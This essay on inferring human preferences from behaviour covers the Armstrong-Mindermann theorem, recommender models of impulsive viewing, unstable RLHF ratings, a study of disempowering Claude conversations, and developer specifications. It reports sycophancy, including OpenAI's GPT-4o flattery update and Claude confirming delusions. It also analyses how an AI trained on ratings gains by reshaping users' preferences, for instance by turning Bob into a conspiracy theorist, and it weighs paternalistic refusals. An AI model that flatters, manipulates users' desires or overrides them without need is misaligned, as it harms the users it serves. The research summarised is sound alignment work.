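Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is much more general. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour:

p(R) = π.

The policy, π, is what the person would do in every possible situation. The planner, p, contains all their skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and the reward function, R.

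The theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no goal at all. The dieter who plans on Friday to refuse cake and eats it on Saturday could be any of these people:

| What she wants | How she decides | What would help her |
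|---|---|---|
| To plan diets on Fridays and eat cake on Saturdays | Perfectly rationally | Serving the cake |
| To keep to her diet | Rationally, apart from present bias | Hiding the cake |
| The opposite of whatever she does | By always picking the worst option | Talking her out of the plan and hiding the cake |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that serve no goal | Nothing in particular |

Only the description of a dieter with present bias sounds realistic. Describing a woman as wanting exactly what she does raises an old problem again, because a utility function can fit any behaviour by giving a score of one to whatever a person did.

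Inverse reinforcement learning has other, milder ambiguities. The unit of reward is arbitrary, as it is for any utility function, but this is harmless. If a person is known to be rational, an observer can separate two possible goals by watching the person in more environments. More observation does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because they assume that the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation.

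An AI cannot protect itself by acting cautiously either. Whatever it does, under some reward function that fits the evidence, its results would fall short of the best possible by at least half the maximum shortfall. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post about the theorem, compares preferences with scientific theories. If two theories always make the same predictions, no data can separate them, but it makes no practical difference which one a scientist uses. The choice matters a great deal with preferences, because an AI that believes the dieter wants cake will serve it, while one that believes she wants to be healthy will hide it.

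### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. Any pair that fits a person's behaviour can be used to generate all of that behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.

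The absurd readings come very close to that minimum. The reading in which the woman wants exactly what she does needs only the program for her behaviour and a line that rewards whatever the program outputs. The sensible reading probably needs a longer program because it has to include facts about her biases, such as how strong her present bias is and whether it is stronger for cake than for wine or when she is tired. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the absurd readings.

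Favouring the simplest explanation of behaviour can't separate a sensible reading from its opposite, because negating both the reward function and the planner predicts the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. A dieter who wants to be healthy and sometimes fails can then be described as wanting to be ill and usually failing.

The mirror-image argument could fail only in an oddly designed programming language, such as one that used a single character for the sensible reading and needed millions for everything else. The claim that the sensible reading is more complex is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to the detail in human biases and to the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour. Even if someone found such a rule, the mirror-image argument would still apply.

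### Assumptions that break the tie

People infer one another's wants all the time and often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so they must be using assumptions that they did not learn from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they include assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, assuming that people seldom aim at the opposite of what they want rules out the explanation that the woman always picks the option she likes least.

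It is less clear where people get these assumptions. Some are probably inborn, since everyone seems to share them, but others vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also note that people disagree about which choices in the Allais problem are rational, and that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. An AI that borrows human assumptions therefore has to borrow a particular person's. For example, Simon's parents would probably see his staying with his girlfriend as weakness, while she would see his plans to leave as fear.

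Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman made an early attempt to build such assumptions into a program in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). They inferred a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, instead of treating every departure from rationality as noise.

Suppose, as before, that the cake is worth 8, refusing it is worth 10, and the dieter's β is 0.7. Suppose also that her choices are slightly noisy, following the logit formula. She then plans to refuse on about 80% of Fridays and eats the cake on about 73% of Saturdays, so she does both on 59% of weekends. Someone with a fixed ranking and noise but no bias would do both on at most 25% of weekends. If the dieter plans to refuse and then eats the cake ten weekends in a row, the evidence favours present bias over pure noise by about 5,000 to 1.

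But suppose refusing is really worth only 7, and her bias is to underrate pleasures that are still a day away by 30%.

| | Present bias | Underrating distant pleasures |
|---|---|---|
| True value of cake and of refusing | 8 and 10 | 8 and 7 |
| How they feel on Friday | 5.6 and 7 | 5.6 and 7 |
| How they feel on Saturday | 8 and 7 | 8 and 7 |

The two explanations predict the same choices with the same probabilities, so observing her for more weekends could not show which is right. An AI should hide the cake if she has present bias, but serve it if she underrates distant pleasures. A programmer who listed present bias as the only possible bias would have chosen between the explanations before collecting any data.

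An AI might find more evidence of a person's desires by looking at how they reach a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She would call his bet if she wanted the money and expected to win because of the odds, but also if she wanted to flatter him and expected to lose because of his confidence. An observer who could see how her brain reached the decision might be able to tell whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards, Bob and winning. Watching her play when she already knows Bob's hand would also help, but only if the observer assumes that she is trying to get what she wants.

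With a strong enough assumption about what people want, even imperfect decisions can reveal a lot about their preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, and whose preferences consist of how they weigh two kinds of mistake. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. This implies that they consider getting wet four times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing. If forecasts were always 0% or 100%, their choices would reveal nothing about this trade-off. The paper proves that uncertainty makes such preferences easier to identify, and that an observer can sometimes identify them exactly even if the person decides imperfectly. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because the set-up already assumes that the person wants to avoid both mistakes.

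### Long sessions and satisfied users

Online platforms have to make inferences like these constantly, since they record what people watch but not what it is worth to them. Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared a platform's user to a party guest with a bowl of chips, work out what can go wrong. In their model, a user goes through a stream of items, such as videos, and four quantities determine the result:

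- v is the average value of an item to the forward-looking part of the user while that part still wants more.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the forward-looking part still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive part, which then starts the next item before the forward-looking part can decide. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

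The forward-looking part wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that it has had enough, but it can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive part. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. The expected net benefit S and the expected session length T are therefore

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The forward-looking part also decides whether to visit in the first place, and stays away if S would be negative. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, making the items more moreish has these effects:

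| p | Session length T | Net benefit S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0, because the user has quit |

Sessions are longest when they no longer benefit the user. A platform that measured only session length (T) would record sessions doubling in length and then lose the user without warning.

Session length doesn't show which kind of change a platform has made. If p stays at 0 and better videos raise q from 0.8 to 8/9, the average session also grows from 5 items to 9, but S rises to 9 instead of falling to 1. Moreishness isn't always harmful. Suppose gripping videos also tend to be better, so that v rises by 0.08 for each 0.1 added to p. The net benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and starts to fall only at higher values of p.

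S leaves out the impulsive part's wishes only because Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that only the forward-looking part counts. If we also counted the pleasure of the extra items and valued each at 1.5, then when p is 0.8, the four extra items would add 2 to the user's benefit instead of subtracting 4. The session would be worth 7 instead of 1, even though the viewing record would be identical.

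Once a platform has decided that the forward-looking part counts, it can look for signs of which part is in control. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying people after sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. A platform could also count its visitors, because longer sessions among fewer people suggest that some users are staying away to protect themselves. Or it could insert a break, after which people who still want more will carry on, but those who were only hooked will often leave. Autoplay has the opposite effect, so if it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably the more moreish of the two. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a designer needs some prior idea of how such features affect people, and can't get it from the data alone.

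### Return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose looking at when people come back instead of how long they stay. They assume that a gripping but worthless session draws a person back only for a short time, while the effect of a worthwhile one lasts longer. In most of their simulations, a session raises the rate of new visits t units of time later by

4a₁e^(−4t) + a₂e^(−t),

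where a₁ is the average number of further visits that the session triggers directly through impulse, and a₂ is the number it triggers through its value to the user. After one unit of time, the impulsive pull has fallen to about 2% of its original strength and the other to about 37%. Visits that come soon after a session therefore carry information about both, and later visits mostly reflect value.

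Agarwal and colleagues prove that a platform with enough data could recover the effects of both impulse and value. The proof requires the effects to fade at different rates, the content to be varied enough, and the platform's choice of content not to depend on the timing of the user's past visits. The last condition is hard to meet because recommendation systems normally respond to a user's history. In simulations, recommending items by their estimated value gave users the highest possible benefit. Recommending by engagement gave them roughly half as much, even when impulse and value were only slightly opposed. The method could not separate the two effects when they faded at the same rate.

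All the users in these tests were simulated, and they behaved as the model assumes. With real people, the method would at best separate a pull that fades quickly from one that fades slowly. Calling the slow one "value" is another normative assumption, since addiction can also last, as it does in smokers who return to cigarettes for decades. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction, and that people may keep returning to a platform that does not serve their goals. They still expect return visits to be a better guide to value than engagement, on average. This is plausible, since other studies have linked value to long-term use.

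### Users who teach the algorithm

People also know that algorithms track their behaviour, and some choose what to watch partly to influence what they will be shown next. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how far ahead users must look for this to be worthwhile. In the paper's model, the forward-looking part of a user decides whether to start an item, the impulsive part determines how long they stay, and the algorithm is designed to maximise total viewing time.

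Suppose a woman gets 10 units of benefit from a lecture, which holds her for 10 minutes, and 8 from a thriller, which holds her for 40. If she accepts everything, the algorithm will show her thrillers. To make lectures the better choice for the algorithm, she has to accept thrillers less than a quarter of the time, and every refusal costs her 8 units. If enough other users like thrillers for the algorithm to show them by default, she will refuse only if she looks ahead by more than

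r(lecture) / (r(lecture) − r(thriller)) = 10 / (10 − 8) = 5 recommendations,

where r is the benefit of an item. If the thriller were worth 9, she would have to look 10 ahead. When she is too short-sighted, she accepts the thrillers and the algorithm gets what it wants. The near desire therefore causes trouble twice, because someone who thinks only of tonight will also make little effort to improve tomorrow's recommendations.

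Shirali finds that a slightly annoying button would help by letting users show disinterest without refusing every thriller. If the annoyance of pressing it amounts to 0.5 units, the woman needs to look only 4.25 recommendations ahead. The button helps least for people whose temptations hold them longest. If thrillers held the woman for only 12.5 minutes, it would help her much more, and she would need to look only about 2 recommendations ahead.

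The model assumes that users know what benefits them and that the algorithm knows their strategies. Neither assumption is quite true, but the model illustrates a further difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning. An AI that treated the woman's refusals only as evidence of her tastes would conclude that she dislikes thrillers, when she enjoys them almost as much as lectures. The AI has to recognise that her refusals are partly instructions.

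The same person may want different things on different occasions. Shirali gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working and finds their favourite singer too distracting, but who may want to hear that singer for hours in the evening. An algorithm that averaged the two occasions would serve neither well.

### Ratings that change

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that records of behaviour are biased towards impulse from the start. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person. This makes them easier to predict, so algorithms trained to predict behaviour learn them best. The algorithms then show people content that produces more reactions of the same kind, and these reactions become the next round of data. Lerman recommends also asking people what they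 want on reflection.

The ratings that chatbot developers collect from people to train reward models can also be unstable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people score chatbots' answers, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) differed by that much, although some of those requests differed in meaning as well as wording.

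In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and that in another 14 the person had constructed one on the spot. The Kanye West answer is an example of the second kind, because a person might see it as balanced one day and evasive the next. These proportions depend on how the researchers read each case. The 44 cases also include only people who had changed their scores by at least 15 points, so they don't show how common such changes are.

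PluriHarms provides a better test of the effect of wording. It includes three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. People's scores for the two requests in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical language.

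Random errors would matter less if they cancelled out, but the less consistent half of the people in PluriHarms rated requests as about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent people reversed the majority's judgement of whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The more consistent people were not necessarily right. Someone who gives nearly everything a high score has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the difference in ratings may come from how the researchers measured consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent people produces better reward models.

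Inattention does not explain all the evidence that people change their answers. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as the years of life they stood to gain, how long they had waited and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

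When given the same choice repeatedly, these people departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and changed their answers more often when the features were evenly split. People who took longer to decide were somewhat less consistent, whereas careless clicking would have made the faster people less consistent.

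Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent reasoning both varied a lot than for people who were stable in both. In three of four comparisons, predictions for the unstable group also became less accurate as more choices separated them from the training data. A developer who trains a system on moral views collected only once would serve these people worst.

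Some people changed in a more orderly way, relying more and more on the one feature that mattered most to them, such as the years of life gained. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. These people may have worked out what they thought as they went along, in which case an AI should follow their later choices. Or they may have grown tired and started using a shortcut, in which case their earlier choices are the better guide. The choices would look the same either way, so the researchers could not tell which explanation was right, even with hundreds of choices from each person. They recommend asking people for their reasons as well. The study lasted only a couple of weeks and used ordinary people instead of doctors, so it can't show how moral views develop over years.

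## What an AI should do when a user's desires conflict

An assistant has to respond to a request even when nobody can tell which of the user's desires is the better guide. If a user asks for the next episode at midnight, for example, the assistant has to either play it or not. Today's chatbots mostly do what the user asks, within limits set by the developer. Developers train them partly on signs that users approve, but a large study of real conversations gives reasons to doubt that approval is a good guide.

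### Approval in the moment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could disempower the user among 1.5 million that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

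Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, as opposed to "shallow preferences" that operate only in particular ones. This resembles Watson's distinction between valuing something and merely wanting it, and is just as hard to apply to Simon. If Claude helped him write a message ending his relationship, whether this disempowered him would depend on whether his values lie with his family, and we can't tell that from a transcript. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could disempower someone.

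One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe cases were rare, according to Anthropic's published summary.

| Potential for | What a severe case looks like | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user | 1 in 1,300 |
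| Inauthentic value judgements | The user routinely hands moral judgements over to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that conflict with the user's values | The user hands over many decisions in several parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. These figures are rough because the model could rate a conversation "moderate" when a human would rate it "severe". In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

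People asked Claude "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepted the answer. Claude was not usually pushing them in a direction they had resisted. Some sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgements or its advice about what to do, but it was still above average when they had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it.

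The fall in approval is partly a product of the method, though it also resembles the familiar pattern of wanting something now and regretting it later. The researchers treated expressions of regret as one sign that people had acted against their values, and people who express regret will naturally give lower ratings. Someone who sent Claude's message and was delighted with the result would not have counted. The exception for false beliefs is more troubling because it weakens the obvious remedy of asking people again later. A person who still believes in the plot against them will say that Claude was very helpful, whereas the late-night viewer can recognise by morning that the episode was a mistake.

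Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model). They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large groups of them. The share of selected answers that were disempowering hardly changed as the groups grew, so the model seemed neither to reward nor to penalise such answers. The prompts were deliberately unrepresentative, but the result suggests that training a chatbot to score well on this preference model would not have removed the problem.

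Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could instead reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they don't regard deference as disempowering in itself. A patient who lets a doctor choose the treatment may know what they value, and may value not having to choose. A thumbs up doesn't show whether someone wants to be free of decisions or has given in to the temptation to avoid them.

When approval has too much influence on training, a model can learn to flatter users. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, notes that OpenAI's own rules discouraged such flattery. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had probably combined to cause the problem. The changes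 included efforts to make better use of user feedback.

### What developers say they want

Anthropic describes how Claude should behave in *Claude's Constitution*, a January 2026 document that plays a large part in Claude's training. The company asks Claude to consider a user's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally", and the goals behind them, and to give weight to the user's long-term flourishing. Anthropic warns that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest "to their long-term detriment", and wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is.

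The constitution allows users to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. Claude should also respect a user's right to make decisions within their own life. If Claude disagrees with how someone wants a bug fixed, it can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug their way.

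When a viewer asks for an episode at midnight, respect for their decisions is a reason to play it, but concern for their flourishing is a reason to at least mention the time. Asking which response the viewer would endorse on reflection doesn't settle the matter, because they might endorse one on Sunday afternoon and the other on Monday night.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the Model Spec's five core values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

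In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's most direct guidance on conflicting desires. OpenAI rejects both a model that aims at immediate approval and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Its models should consider how a user might respond to more information or time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition would let an AI act on such a prediction, whereas OpenAI lets a model use it only as a reason to raise the question with the user.

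According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping a user compare job offers may assume they still want predictable hours if they once said so, as long as it tells them it is assuming this and lets them correct it.

Anthropic relies more on Claude's own judgement about what is good for people, while OpenAI relies more on a chain of command that ranks instructions from the company, developers and users. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that if the company trained its models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In the midnight example, the two approaches would probably lead to much the same behaviour: the AI would give a brief reminder at most and then play the episode. Both companies are describing how they intend their models to behave. Anthropic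 acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports a similar admission from OpenAI.

### Doing what the user asks now

The simplest policy is to play the episode without comment. The viewer is an adult, the request is clear, and they will lose only forty minutes of sleep. An assistant that always follows the latest instruction is easy to predict and never has to decide which desire is the person's own.

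But letting later instructions replace earlier ones favours temptations over plans, because plans come first. Whenever the two conflict, the assistant follows the temptation. If a viewer asked on Sunday for help getting to sleep by eleven, the assistant would act on that request only on nights when the viewer wasn't tempted to stay up.

When an act can't be undone, following the latest instruction can favour the far desire. If Simon, alone one evening, asks the assistant to send his girlfriend a message ending the relationship, the assistant will send it, and by the time he sees her and changes his mind, it may be too late. The policy therefore favours whichever desire is strongest when the decisive act becomes possible, and this timing is a poor reason to favour either desire.

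### Serving the long-term self

An assistant could instead apply the long-run criterion, which ignores the extra weight people give to the present, and refuse to play the episode. This would be paternalistic, because the assistant would be overruling an adult about their own evening based on a value judgement the adult may not share.

An assistant that refused to play episodes it expected the viewer to regret would also make many mistakes. Suppose it can predict with 80% accuracy whether the viewer will regret an episode, and the viewer regrets one in ten. Out of 100 requests, it would rightly refuse 8 of the 10 that the viewer would regret, and wrongly refuse 18 of the other 90. More than two-thirds of its refusals would be mistakes. If the viewer regretted half of the episodes, it would refuse 40 rightly and 10 wrongly, so only a fifth of its refusals would be mistakes, but the viewing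 record alone doesn't show how often the viewer regrets watching. Regret also reflects only the viewer's opinion the next morning, when they have to get up and no longer value the pleasure of the night before.

An assistant needs far less certainty to justify a reminder than a refusal, because a mistaken reminder takes only a few seconds, while a mistaken refusal stops the viewer from watching the episode. The case for overriding people is stronger when a mistake could be catastrophic than when they want to watch one more episode. Sharma and colleagues, who generally want AI to leave people's values to them, think immediate safety should come first when a user is in an acute crisis.

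### Acting only where the motives agree

If the assistant has no right to choose between the viewer's motives, it could act on its own when they don't conflict and ask when they do. Wentworth's committee behaves this way when each member has a veto, and the approach resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule of leaving disputed options unranked. For example, if someone cancels the viewer's first meeting on Tuesday, the assistant can set the alarm later, because this serves the desire for sleep without interfering with the desire for entertainment.

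The policy works well for alarms but helps little with the episode, where the viewer's motives conflict. If the viewer usually finishes three episodes a night, the assistant will ask its question more than a thousand times a year. The viewer will answer at midnight, when the immediate desire is strongest, so asking may only be a slower way of following the latest instruction. The wording of the question could also sway the answer.

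The assistant also cannot avoid the choice by waiting for a reply. Waiting favours entertainment if the television plays the next episode automatically, and sleep if it stops. Someone has to choose that default, although the viewer could do so in advance.

### Helping people keep their commitments

Letting the viewer choose in advance suggests a more promising policy, in which the assistant helps people keep to rules they have set for themselves. This policy is hard to apply when someone later wants to break their own rule. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant cannot respect both her earlier and her present wishes.

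OpenAI's Model Spec includes a similar case, in which a user has asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If they then ask for a chocolate lava cake, the model checks whether they want to make an exception and places the order if they do. If they mention the rule when they ask, it orders the cake straight away. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* adds that the model should order cupcakes for their child's class without asking, since the rule was about impulses. By the same approach, an AI would remind the late-night viewer once of Sunday's request and play the episode if they insist.

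Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to bind themselves more tightly than this, by making rules that are at least considerably inconvenient to override.

Even a short delay might be enough. With the dieter's numbers (8 for the episode now, 10 for the extra sleep tomorrow and a β of 0.7), the viewer would choose the episode at midnight, because it would feel worth 8 and the sleep only 7. But suppose that on Sunday the viewer had told the assistant to wait ten minutes before starting anything after eleven. The episode would no longer be immediate, so at midnight it would feel worth only 5.6, and the viewer would go to bed without the assistant having to judge what was good for them. This works only if ten minutes is long enough for the episode to stop counting as "now", which nobody has established, and if the viewer doesn't spend the wait watching videos on their phone.

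People are not always good at choosing rules for themselves, though, as the gym contracts and self-imposed savings penalties showed. Their circumstances can also change, as Alice's would if her health improved. Simon might have promised to leave his girlfriend only because his parents were in the room. An assistant that enforced every promise would sometimes enforce a mistake or another person's wishes.

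One compromise is to let people change any rule, but have the change take effect the next day. The viewer could then drop the eleven o'clock rule whenever they liked, but not in time to watch this episode. This assumes that decisions about tomorrow deserve more respect than decisions about tonight. A viewer who thinks their Sunday self is too strict could reject that assumption, and the assistant would have no neutral way to answer them. They could, however, choose not to make rules at all, an option a paternalistic assistant would not give them.

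### Norms for the assistant's role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the use of utility functions. They propose that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated by the people its behaviour affects, rather than start from the user's preferences. For example, we expect different things of a bartender and a doctor when someone asks for another drink, and neither has to work out the person's utility function first.

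On this approach, what the assistant should do at midnight depends on its purpose. A television's voice control should play the episode. A sleep coach the viewer has signed up for should object, perhaps more than once. A general-purpose assistant is harder to place, because it does the work of both and has no long-established role to copy. Anthropic's comparison with a trusted friend is one attempt to give it a role. A friend whom the viewer had asked for help on Sunday would probably say something at midnight, but wouldn't stop the viewer from watching.

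Norms can conflict, just as desires can. Anthropic's constitution appeals to humanity's accumulated wisdom, which counts against "enabling unhealthy patterns" but also against paternalism and moralising. If a tired friend asks for a fifth episode, playing it could be enabling and refusing could be paternalistic. It also matters who negotiates the norms. A streaming company would prefer that assistants never mention bedtime, and it is likely to be better organised than tired viewers. Role-based norms still have the advantage that people can argue about them in public, unlike preferences that an AI has privately inferred.

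### When the assistant changes the desires

All these policies assume that the viewer's desires exist independently of the assistant. Armstrong's example of the two philosophers showed how an AI could create the preferences it then satisfies. Carroll and colleagues work out when ordinary training would reward an AI for doing so.

In this model, a person rates the AI's actions according to their current state of mind, which includes their beliefs, emotions and preferences, and the AI's actions can change that state. For example, Bob starts out not wanting to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some, he rates this at −100 and becomes a conspiracy theorist. From then on, he rates it at +100 each time the AI shows him more.

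Suppose developers train the AI to maximise the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Over ten steps, showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 points. In Carroll and colleagues' example, converting him is the best policy whenever there are more than two steps. They argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise long-run clicks have roughly this objective. This can happen without anyone intending it, because changing Bob is one way to earn a high score.

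Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would remove the AI's reason to convert him, but it would also give the AI no reason to let him abandon his beliefs if he had been a conspiracy theorist from the start. Carroll and colleagues call this problem lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. It would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

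We can't assume that the unconverted Bob is the real one, because the same numbers could describe someone who hates running until a friend drags them out a few times, and most people would be glad of that influence. As Carroll and colleagues point out, changing the story can change our view of whether the influence is acceptable, even though the mathematics stays the same. A developer therefore can't write a formula that separates good influence from bad using only the ratings and how they change.

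This affects every policy for the midnight episode. An assistant that follows the latest instruction and is rewarded for satisfying users could learn to reassure the viewer that six hours' sleep is plenty, which would bring more requests for episodes and fewer complaints. An assistant that serves the long-term self could persuade the viewer to adopt long-term goals that are easy to meet. One that asks the viewer could learn which wording gets the answer it needs, and one that enforces commitments could suggest easy rules. Even the norms for an assistant's role could shift as people get used to how assistants behave.

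Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what an AI should aim for when preferences change, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each definition either encouraged some influence that people would not want or was so cautious that the AI could do nothing in many situations. Training an AI to look only a few steps ahead gives it less reason to persuade people slowly, but can create other incentives to influence them.

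They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, in ways both find acceptable, without a theory of how to do it. But a friend has not learned what works by trying it on millions of other people. An assistant that repeats Sunday's request in the viewer's own words also influences the viewer, who can still recognise where the words came from and ignore them. The viewer would not have that protection if a developer had trained the assistant to find whichever sentence gets the most people to go to bed, or to keep watching.
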